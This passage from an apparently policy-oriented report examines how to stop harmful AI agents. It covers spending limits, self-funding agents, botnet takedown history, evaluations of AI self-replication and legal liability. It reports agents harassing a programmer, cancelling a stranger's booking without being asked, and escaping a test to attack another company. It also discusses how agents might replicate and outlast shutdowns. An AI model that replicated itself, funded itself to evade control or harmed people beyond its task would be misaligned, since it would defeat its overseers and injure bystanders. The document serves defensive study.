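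The strictest limits would be in the wallet, so they would hold even if the agent malfunctioned. They could include a spending cap, a list of permitted recipients and a way to cancel the agent's access. Gong also wants a record linking each payment to the instruction behind it and to proof that the seller delivered, but notes that the industry has no common format for such records.

The proposal suits a bank that has to explain its agents' actions to a regulator. A hobbyist might accept a spending cap but is unlikely to keep the records, and a fraudster can falsify them. The limits mainly protect the operator's money. The agent MJ Rathbun could have published its attack on Scott Shambaugh without exceeding any spending cap.

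### Agents that fund themselves

A few projects aim to remove the operator from the payments. The best known is Conway, whose open-source program, the Automaton, pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet. It checks its balance at regular intervals and, according to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, spends less when money runs low. Bankless and Conway Research both say that the agent stops when it can no longer pay.

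The project also sells servers and model access through Conway Cloud. Customers pay in stablecoins and, according to Bankless, need no account or identity check. This removes an obstacle for agents. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models trying to copy themselves onto rented servers had particular difficulty with identity checks.

Through Conway, an agent can buy its own computing without a card or a named customer. It is much less clear whether such agents can earn enough to cover their costs. Conway Research warns that the software is early-stage and may break, and there appear to be no published figures on how many Automatons have done so.

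An agent can cost very little to run, though. Suppose it rents a $5 server and uses a model that charges $1 per million input tokens. At OpenClaw's default of about 4.8 million tokens a day, it would cost about $149 a month, ignoring the model's output. To cover that, it would need about 430 sales a month at the average x402 payment of 35 cents. If it started afresh at every wake-up, its monthly cost would fall to between $8 and $12, or about 23 to 35 sales. At that cost, a person could put $100 in its wallet and it would run for eight months or more, even if its income were cut off.

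Freezing an agent's savings would be faster. If Circle froze the wallet of an Automaton that keeps its money in USDC, the Automaton couldn't pay for its next server unless somebody sent it more money. Conway Cloud also has an owner who could switch the agents off. Its creator, who uses the name Sigil, reports buying physical machines for it.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that buys virtual private servers with Bitcoin and installs copies of itself on them, starting from one server that a person sets up. Before any full-scale release, its developers ran the same code on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market. This test is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it can't show how real hosts would respond to complaints about such a customer or whether real buyers would pay for its services.

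#### The warning from IC3

In a June 2026 survey led by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic group, Allen and colleagues warned about what they call unstoppable autonomous agents. Nobody could shut these agents down, and they might have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. The researchers say someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself.

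A year earlier, Marino and Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, had argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) that the unusual properties of cryptocurrency could lead to new kinds of harm. (Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain.) Allen and colleagues give some of the reasons. A bank or online marketplace can suspend an account and reverse a fraudulent payment, but a blockchain payment is final, the wallet's owner may be anonymous, and a bad reputation comes too late to help the first victims.

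One proposal is to build limits into the payment system, such as a cap on how fast an agent can spend and an automatic suspension when its spending looks abnormal. These limits could contain a malfunctioning agent, but they would be less effective against an operator who can choose a wallet without them. They may also fail to stop an agent that sends abusive messages, because its spending may never look abnormal.

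The word "unstoppable" also goes beyond what anyone has demonstrated. An agent with money that nobody can freeze still needs a server and a model, and whoever supplies them can usually turn them off. The danger is greater if many suppliers accept anonymous payment and ignore complaints, because the agent could then keep buying replacements. Allen and colleagues leave open which of these threats are realistic.

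### The dispute over anonymous payments

In *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Tews and Kolpakov (2026) argue that payments between unidentified agents fit poorly with three sets of American rules. The Bank Secrecy Act requires financial firms to know their customers and report suspicious activity. Sanctions law forbids payments to people on sanctions lists, which is hard to obey when the recipient is unknown. The "travel rule" requires financial firms to pass on the names of payer and recipient with larger transfers. Tews and Kolpakov single out Conway because it aims to remove the points where a human must give permission.

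They also suggest that an agent paying in USDC without human approval may be doing regulated money transmission. This is doubtful for an agent that only pays its own bills, since the 2013 guidance excludes people who spend cryptocurrency on their own purchases. It is more plausible for an agent that moves money for strangers. The worry about sanctions is stronger, because an American host that accepts anonymous stablecoins may be unable to tell whether its customer is on a sanctions list.

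Supporters of open payment systems argue that card fees and sign-up forms are out of proportion for agents' purchases, which can be worth only a few cents. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, want anyone to be able to connect an agent without permission from a large cloud company, just as anyone can put up a website. They studied Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents that accepts both cryptocurrency and ordinary payments through Stripe. Anonymous payment also protects dissidents and other vulnerable people whom identity checks on servers put at risk.

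The benefits of cryptocurrency for agents are still mostly predictions. Allen and colleagues find its low fees promising but say the industry has yet to show with numbers that its systems serve agents better than centralised ones. Agentverse's use of Stripe suggests that agents can trade with one another without every payment being anonymous. A host could accept anonymous payments up to a spending threshold, but a harmful agent on a $5 server would probably stay below it, as it would with the thresholds for AI computing.

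## What botnet takedowns achieved and how long it lasted

Police and companies have spent nearly twenty years shutting down botnets, which are sets of computers controlled by whoever infected them. Like the operator of a harmful agent, a botnet's operator can stay anonymous, live in another country and work through rented servers. Researchers have followed several botnet takedowns for months or years, which nobody appears to have done for agents.

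### How operators command a botnet

A botnet grows when malware infects computers whose owners usually don't notice. Each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a command server for instructions, such as the text of a spam message and the addresses to send it to. If the server goes offline, the bots keep running but get no new instructions, so the server is the obvious target for a takedown.

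Operators try to make the server easy to replace. Bots normally look for it under a domain name, which the operator can point at a new machine. Computers infected with Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows machines from November 2008, calculated 250 new domain names every day and tried to contact them (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*). Defenders had to block all 250, because the operators needed to register only one to reach their bots. A later version generated 50,000 names a day.

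In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another, so they don't need a central server. Sality, one such botnet, had as many as a million infected machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). On 31 August 2026 investigators disrupted it by sinkholing, which redirects the bots' traffic away from the criminals' systems, usually to a server that the defenders control. A sinkhole can also log the IP address of every bot that contacts it, so researchers can count the computers still infected.

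### Disconnecting a host: McColo, 2008

McColo was a hosting company in California that housed the command servers of several of the largest spam botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, sent evidence about its customers to the two carriers that connected it to the internet, and both cut it off. They didn't need a court order, because their contracts allowed them to drop a customer that broke their terms.

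Worldwide spam fell almost immediately, by between half and three-quarters according to different email-filtering companies. But a few days later McColo came back online for some hours through another carrier, and Rustock's operators used the time to move their command system to servers in Russia. Srizbi's bots had a list of fallback domain names. The security firm FireEye registered those names for a while to keep the operators out, but stopped because of the cost, and the operators regained control before the end of the month. Google found that spam had returned to its old level by March 2009, about four months after the disconnection.

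A host that ignores complaints still depends on carriers that may act on those complaints. The spammers lost their servers but kept their infected computers, and they needed only a brief chance to reconnect to them.

### Seizing servers and domains: Rustock, 2011

Microsoft prepared more thoroughly for its action against Rustock. It sued the unknown operators in a federal court in Seattle, arguing among other things that their spam infringed its trademarks. The court granted a secret seizure order, so the operators had no warning. On 16 March 2011, Microsoft's staff and US marshals took servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities. Microsoft had also arranged to block the domain names that the bots would try after losing those servers.

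Worldwide spam fell by about a third, according to the security company Symantec. Microsoft counted about 1.6 million IP addresses infected with Rustock at the time of the seizure and about 700,000 three months later, and the botnet never returned.

Rustock's command servers were at ordinary American hosting companies, which is also where many harmful agents are likely to be. The hosts didn't discover the botnet, but they had to comply once Microsoft had a court order. Microsoft could afford the investigation and the lawsuit and had a commercial reason to pay for them, but someone an agent has defamed can rarely afford either.

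### Giving the bots new orders: Coreflood and Emotet

Defenders can also take over the command server and send the bots their own commands. In April 2011 the US Justice Department obtained warrants for five servers and 29 domain names belonging to Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. A federal court in Connecticut also allowed the government to run a substitute server, which sent a stop command to any American bot that contacted it for instructions.

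The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the substitute server had to keep repeating the order. Within ten days, contacts from infected American computers had fallen by about 90%. Some owners had removed the malware, but other computers had only stopped contacting the server until their next restart. The FBI was more cautious about uninstalling the malware, since that would change files on a stranger's computer. It did so only for owners who agreed in writing. Those owners had about 19,000 infected machines in total.

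European police went further against Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of several hundred servers under their national criminal laws. Dutch police used a legal power to hack into the system. The police then sent the infected computers a program, written by Germany's federal police, that removed Emotet on 25 April. They did not ask each owner for permission.

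Emotet was inactive for about ten months. In November 2021 its operators began rebuilding it through Trickbot, another botnet, whose infected computers downloaded a new version of Emotet. The police had cleaned the old bots, but some of the people who could build new ones were still free.

### Returning again and again: Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have repeatedly attacked the malware that criminals use to get into victims' computers. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates this campaign, Operation Endgame. Each country's police act under warrants from their own courts. The table lists five of the main rounds.

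| Round | Main targets | Servers and domains | Action against suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Pikabot, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Trickbot, Qakbot, DanaBot | About 300 servers, 650 domains | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 servers, 20 domains | One arrest |
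| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | Hundreds of servers | €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains | Searches and other investigative action in the Netherlands |

The operations have helped many victims. In June 2026 the authorities recovered 27 million stolen log-ins, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reports that they removed SocGholish from 15,000 websites. *Opération Endgame* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the freezing of cryptocurrency, which the criminals could have used to rebuild.

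Several names appear twice in the table. Bumblebee and Trickbot were targets in both 2024 and 2025. StealC, which steals passwords, was a target in June 2026. Five months later, police dismantled another 102 of its servers, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The criminals may have set up these servers after June, or the police may have missed them the first time. Either way, StealC was still operating on a considerable scale after a major international takedown.

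The Gootloader malware survived for years before its takedown. The US Justice Department says it had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), the Dutch police's statement on the November round, says Gootloader had been hard to catch because its developers kept changing how it worked. Otto mentions no arrests in that round, and if the developers are still free, they may well try again.

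### How quickly owners cleaned their computers: Conficker

A takedown that cuts off the operator leaves the malware on the infected computers. Asghari and colleagues studied how long it stays, using almost six years of sinkhole logs from Conficker. A coalition of companies and researchers had taken control of Conficker's domain names in early 2009. The operators briefly regained access to part of the botnet that March and later abandoned it, so any later decline in infections came mostly from owners cleaning or replacing their computers.

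Infected machines were hard to count because many internet providers regularly give customers new IP addresses. In Germany an address typically changed every day, so the same computer would appear in a week's log under several addresses, while in the Netherlands a customer could keep one address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore used the average number of addresses seen in an hour and compared it with the number of broadband customers in each of 62 countries.

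The number of infected computers peaked around the end of 2010. In the median country it then fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the defenders neutralised the botnet.

Some countries had set up national centres to speed up this work by collecting data on infections, passing it to internet providers and helping customers remove the malware. Conficker did not disappear noticeably faster in those countries. Only about seven of the 62 countries had such a centre, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but not a large one. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw no urgency in cleaning up a botnet that nobody controlled any more.

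The remaining infections mattered because a computer with Conficker is usually vulnerable to other malware too. About 15% of the IP addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole.

### How quickly sellers came back: DDoS-for-hire

Websites called booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which come from many machines at once. Their customers need little technical skill, and subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Because a booter is a small illegal business on rented infrastructure, it resembles a privately run agent more closely than a botnet of hijacked computers does.

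In December 2018, police seized 15 domains used by booters, which are services that sell DDoS attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter quickly continued under a new domain name.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. In May 2023 police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters. British police also set up fake booters that warned visitors they were breaking the law.

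Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine booters lost domains in both waves. After the second, they typically had a site running within an hour of registering a new domain, so they had probably learned to prepare. They may also have learned to avoid American companies, since registrars in the United States had sold 88% of the domains in the first wave but only 69% of those in the second.

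The replacement sites had 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals, perhaps because many customers never found the new addresses or were afraid to use them. At least two operators gave up openly, and one wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable".

The number of attacks recovered much sooner. Vu and colleagues compared four sources of data and found that the first wave's effect lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. New booters, or other methods of attack, probably replaced those that had closed.

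### What before-and-after data can prove

Vu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how far attacks fell below the level expected from earlier trends and the time of year. The table converts their results into percentages. Brackets show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. The figures from the two honeypots, decoy machines that attackers try to misuse, and from the security company Netscout cover attacks using UDP, an internet protocol that booters often exploit.

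| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated effect of the first wave | Estimated effect of Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% fall (3–62%) | 37% fall |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% fall (13–63%) | No significant change |
| Netscout's customers | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% fall (4–26%) | 18% fall |
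| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | 13% fall (5–20%) | No significant change |

The last column gives reason to doubt that the takedown caused the whole fall. The first wave came eleven days before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway. In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much in December 2021, when nobody had seized half the market. The other two sources showed no significant fall that year, which is the best evidence that the takedown had an effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit because it may combine the effects of the takedown and the holiday.

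Before-and-after data is more convincing when the change is sudden and large. Spam fell within hours of McColo's disconnection, and no holiday or gradual trend would produce such a drop. A decline of a few weeks is much harder to attribute to a particular event, especially when police make arrests, seize domains and run fake websites at around the same time. The data might then show that the campaign worked, but not which part of it was responsible.

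From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search advertisements warning people in the UK that booters are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The comparison with other countries is better evidence than the British figures alone, since a worldwide change in the market should have affected every country. The benefit disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

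The 2022 operation looks like a great success when judged only by visits to the seized booters, but the number of attacks dipped only briefly. For agents, the equivalent of visits is the number of accounts a provider bans, and the equivalent of attacks is the harm agents do, which nobody has reliably counted.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

A model provider is in some ways like a botnet's command server. An agent's program gets its next step from the model, as a bot gets commands from its server, so the agent can't plan anything once the provider revokes its API key. The police had to find Emotet's servers and break into them, but a provider already controls its own computers and can close an account under its terms of service.

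A provider could in theory copy the Coreflood operation too. OpenClaw carries out the tool calls it receives, so a provider could answer an agent's next request with an instruction to shut the program down. But this would mean deliberately running a command on a customer's machine, and the American government asked for a court's permission before it did something similar. No provider appears to have tried it. Refusing to answer the request would have nearly the same effect without the legal risk.

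The comparison is weaker once the operator responds. A botnet's operator who loses every command server also loses contact with thousands of computers and may have to infect new ones. An agent's operator still has the agent's files and accounts, and only has to enter an API key for another company's model. Criminals who planned ahead, as Srizbi's operators did with their fallback domains, would already have a second provider's key.

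Botnets also differ from agents on rented servers in who owns the machines. The computers in a botnet belong to victims, so defenders have to avoid damaging them and persuade their owners to clean them. An agent's server normally belongs to a host, and the person renting it is responsible for the agent. The host can switch off the server without harming a stranger's files or waiting years for someone to install an update. A long decline like Conficker's is unlikely, because a server can't stay infected after the host deletes it.

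However, this also means that the operator of a harmful agent may want to restore it after a takedown, whereas most people who learn that their computer is in a botnet want the malware gone. The FBI could ask Coreflood's victims for consent to remove it. Some agent cases do involve victims, such as people whose computers received OpenClaw through a tampered software update, or the owner of a cloud account that somebody else has taken over. In those cases the host or provider can contact the victim, and the botnet experience applies more directly.

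#### How much a shutdown achieves when the operator has a backup

An operator who has saved a copy of the agent's files can restore it faster than most botnets or booters recovered, because a new installation of OpenClaw takes about 20 minutes.

If each host took two days to act on a complaint and the operator needed an hour to move the agent to a new server, the agent would be online for 48 of every 49 hours, or 98% of the time. Hosts would have to act within an hour of each move to keep it offline half the time. A single host could hardly do this, because each move takes the agent to a company that has never received a complaint about it.

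Booters lost most of their visitors when they changed web addresses, and some agents would suffer a similar loss. An agent that sells something, runs a scam under a familiar name or has built up a reputation on GitHub depends on people recognising it. Closing the accounts it uses to deal with the public could therefore do more lasting damage than closing its server. But an agent that sends abuse to one person has no customers to lose and can continue with only a new account and the victim's address.

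Whether a takedown lasts probably depends most on how determined the operator is. Almost half of the booters in the first wave didn't return, and Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may mainly drive out people who weren't very committed. If so, a shutdown should work well against a hobbyist whose agent has got out of control. The operators of MJ Rathbun and the DN42 agent stopped their agents themselves once the consequences became clear, and would have had little reason to rebuild them on another host. A professional fraudster is more like the booter operators who were back within a day.

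The comparison with botnets is also limited by the amount of work a takedown takes. Microsoft and the police could justify months of work against Rustock because one operation affected over a million computers. Taking down an agent usually stops only that agent. Investigators are unlikely to prepare a sealed lawsuit or an operation in nine countries for that, so a company would have to do it through its ordinary complaints process. Police operations make more sense against someone who runs hundreds of agents, or a reseller who supplies many operators with stolen keys.

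### Agents that copy themselves

An agent that could copy itself to new machines would be harder to stop, though how much harder would depend on where its model runs. If every copy used a commercial model through the same API key, the provider could disable them all at once by revoking the key. If each copy instead carried or downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on the machine it had reached, there would be no key to revoke, and no company would see all the copies' requests.

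#### What models could do in 2025

RepliBench, published in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills an agent would need to replicate itself, using 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI worked backwards from replication and concluded that an agent must be able to get hold of a model's files, obtain money and computers, install copies, and keep them running.

The five models in the tests could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that kept running reliably. AISI concluded that none was a credible threat at the time, but that they were improving quickly.

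The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. This score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of solving it. The measure makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how reliable the models were. Reliability matters because an agent with a long series of steps to complete can fail if it gets any one of them wrong.

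The result on identity checks gives some support for requiring them for server rentals. But all five models are now far behind the leading ones, so the result doesn't show that today's agents would fail the same checks. An agent could also avoid the checks by buying from a seller that doesn't ask for identification, as some self-funding agents do, or by breaking into someone else's computer.

A May 2026 study, covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, tested AI models on the whole process of replicating themselves by hacking. In about a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's. Experts who spoke to Live Science still thought it was too soon to panic.

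#### Anthropic's experiments of October 2026

The models in that comparison are commercial, and their files are not public. In the Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small open-weight models could spread among cheap household devices such as TV boxes. These devices are often poorly secured, and their owners seldom check what the software is doing.

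In one experiment, the researchers found that such hardware can run a fairly capable model, though very slowly. They connected 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each and divided Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, among them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, the model would need about an hour to write a post as long as MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, plus the time to process the instructions.

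In another test, a smaller model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. Ordinary malware lacks this ability. Programmers have to prepare a normal worm for each kind of device, while an AI model can work out how to use an unfamiliar one.

The researchers also built an isolated network of eight simulated devices and told models to spread across it. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Leaving notes for later copies helped raise the success rate for setting up a model from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

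No model in these experiments was both small enough for the devices and good enough to complete the process. Even the 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 boxes, and GLM-5.2 is larger. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a small model reached that level.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the models, that the models had orders to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a password. The missing password is the most serious of these problems, because a model would often have to break into a real device first. Anthropic's researchers themselves call the results an upper limit for that reason. The orders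 to spread matter less for private agents, because a malicious operator could give the same orders. But because the models had those orders, the experiment didn't test whether a model would copy itself unprompted.

No such agent appears to have spread outside a test. Saxton quotes the Anthropic researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In July 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's test and attacked Hugging Face, which showed that an agent can break into other companies' systems. But OpenAI did not report that the agents had installed copies of their own model there.

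#### Stopping one

If an agent of this kind spread, it would probably spread slowly at first. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months. Defenders would have some time to react while few devices were infected, if somebody noticed the spread.

After that, the comparison with botnets would fit much better than it does for an ordinary agent. The machines would belong to people who hadn't agreed to run the software, and defenders would have to find and clean them one by one. A decline like Conficker's, 37% a year, would barely slow a worm that doubled every few days. The worm would keep growing until it ran short of vulnerable devices, as Conficker apparently did. Owners of TV boxes might respond even more slowly than owners of Windows computers, which at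 least received automatic updates and a removal tool from Microsoft.

Defenders would also lose methods that worked against earlier botnets. The Coreflood and Emotet operations succeeded because the bots took orders from whoever controlled the servers. An agent that makes its own decisions doesn't need to contact anyone, so defenders might find no server to seize and no way to send an uninstall order. Even a working stop order can leave some bots running. Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet that infected home routers and video recorders, received one in 2023, and a significant part of it was still active nearly two years later.

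The model's size could help defenders. The files for a model with 26 billion parameters take up more than ten gigabytes even when compressed, far more than ordinary malware. A worm could pass them from device to device, but Zhou and Freeman note that it could also download them again from a public website. In that case the website could block the downloads and would have a list of the IP addresses that requested them. Internet providers could use the list to contact the owners of infected devices, although an owner whose television still works may see no reason to unplug the box.

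## Who is legally responsible, and proposals for sharing the work

Courts can't fine or imprison an AI agent, so when one does harm, they have to look for a responsible person or company. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for insurance specialists, treats it as settled that agents aren't legal persons in any jurisdiction and that their actions count as their owners' actions. Li cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because agents lack intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for.

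This lets a victim know whom to blame, but not whether that person broke the law. Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and the operator may have known nothing about the agent's bad behavior.

### Claims against the operator

Negligence is the legal claim that best fits a careless operator, because it doesn't require intent. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, the victim has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. A court could ask, for example, whether a reasonable person would let an agent publish posts about strangers without anyone reading them first. Before February 2026, an operator could have argued that nobody expected an agent to attack a volunteer programmer, but that argument is much weaker now that the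 MJ Rathbun case is well known.

Damage is often the harder part to prove. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and broken property, but are more reluctant when the loss is purely financial or emotional. A claim by the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would be worth less than a lawyer charges for an hour. The DN42 participants would have no claim for the planned scan, because it never began.

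Defamation is a more natural claim for someone in Scott Shambaugh's position because it concerns harm to reputation. The person suing must identify a false statement of fact, since insulting opinions generally don't count. American law also requires proof of fault, which for a private person usually means showing at least negligence. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. MJ Rathbun's operator denied reading the post before it appeared, so a public figure would have had great difficulty proving either.

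The operator's behaviour afterwards could matter more. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of the angry reaction, told the agent to act more professionally and left it running. If the agent had then attacked someone else, the operator could hardly have argued that the attack was unforeseeable.

Computer-misuse law depends most heavily on intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. More relevant to the gym case is Australia's offence of unauthorised access, which requires that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Andrew asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list, and by his account he learned only afterwards that it had cancelled a stranger's booking. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove that he knew the access was unauthorised. He would have known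 what he was asking for if he had then told the agent to remove the next person too.

This leaves a gap in the criminal law. Someone who knowingly cancels a stranger's booking by hand may commit an offence, while someone whose agent does it unasked may not. The gap doesn't always protect operators, because courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

A victim may also be able to sue a company. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. According to Li, the court held that both Workday and the employer using its software could be directly liable. The ruling was preliminary, and Workday had sold its software specifically for screening applicants. A model provider is much further removed from what a stranger's OpenClaw agent does.

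The victim needs evidence, whoever the defendant is. Li points out that it is hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why, because agents leave few records of their actions and don't behave the same way every time.

### The EU AI Act and personal use

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers its existing definitions broad enough to cover them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law*. The Act gives different duties to an AI system's "provider", who develops it and supplies it or puts it into service, and its "deployer", who uses it.

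The EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat an activity as professional if a person regularly earns money from it, and never treat crime as purely personal, even when the offender gains nothing. They still apply the exclusion to other unlawful behaviour, such as a breach of data-protection rules, but the laws that the behaviour breaks continue to apply.

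Andrew's gym bookings would therefore count as personal use, and MJ Rathbun's unpaid work on scientific software probably would too. A fraudster's agent would not count. But ending the personal-use exclusion would make little difference to most victims, because most of the duties on deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets into a school. An agent that harasses a programmer doesn't obviously fit a high-risk category.

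The exclusion also may not fully protect hobbyists. It covers only deployers' duties, and the European Commission considers someone who develops an AI system and then uses it to be both its provider and its deployer. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction no longer holds when a user takes an open-weight model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database. It is unclear whether installing OpenClaw and writing a persona file counts as developing a system, but someone who writes their own agent program has a weaker case for being only a user.

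### The makers of open-source agent software

The EU AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or have transparency duties. One transparency duty is to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty might apply to OpenClaw, since its agents write to strangers. But it would have changed little in the cases described earlier, because the agents MJ Rathbun and JertLinc3522 both presented themselves as AI.

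The high-risk exception could matter more. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under these guidelines, a general-purpose AI system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. OpenClaw can do many kinds of tasks, including sorting job applications, so its makers might lose the exemption under this reading. Recent amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the makers would still have time to prepare.

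The project's legal status also affects whether the Act applies. The Act covers suppliers who act in the course of a commercial activity, even if they charge nothing. A programmer with a weekend project probably falls outside this definition, but a foundation sponsored by OpenAI is harder to classify.

Other European laws apply to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) includes the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software. A new directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. These laws deal mainly with insecure or defective products, so they do little for someone harmed by an operator whose agent works as intended.

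### What the Act requires of model providers

The AI Act's strictest rules on misuse apply to the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this and names four risks that every such company must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

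This could help against an agent that breaks into government networks, but one nasty blog post or one cancelled booking is far too small to be a systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the code's access controls stop working once a customer has access, because they don't let the company control how the customer builds the model into an agent.

The Commission's guidelines suggest a narrower duty that might suit private agents better. The Commission expects providers to take appropriate measures when they learn, for instance from a report, that a particular customer is using a system for a prohibited practice. Any monitoring must not become general surveillance of customers. This currently applies only to practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring.

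### Official guidance in Singapore and China

Singapore has published some of the most specific advice on OpenClaw. In May 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority released a case study on using the program responsibly. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) turned that advice into separate lists for individuals and organisations.

| Subject | Individuals | Organisations |
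|---|---|---|
| Where to run it | Not on devices with sensitive data | Not in critical systems or with sensitive data |
| Access | An account without administrator rights | Several agents with narrow tasks and their own credentials |
| Human approval | For high-stakes and irreversible actions | The same, including messages to outsiders, with technical enforcement |
| Outgoing connections | No specific advice | Through a server that enforces rules and keeps records |
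| Records | No specific advice | Log every action so that it can be traced |

The advice isn't binding, and most of it protects the operator's own data. Traceable logs and approval of outgoing messages would help outsiders most, but they appear only in the list for organisations. The agency advises organisations to move OpenClaw's logs out of the default "/tmp" directory, which many computers clear when they restart. A hobbyist who keeps the default could therefore lose evidence without meaning to. The infocomm authority also recommends giving agents separate digital identities, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026).

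In March 2026, Chinese authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to People Matters. The instruction protects the state's own information and places no duty on private individuals who run agents on rented servers.

### Extending oversight through hosts and websites

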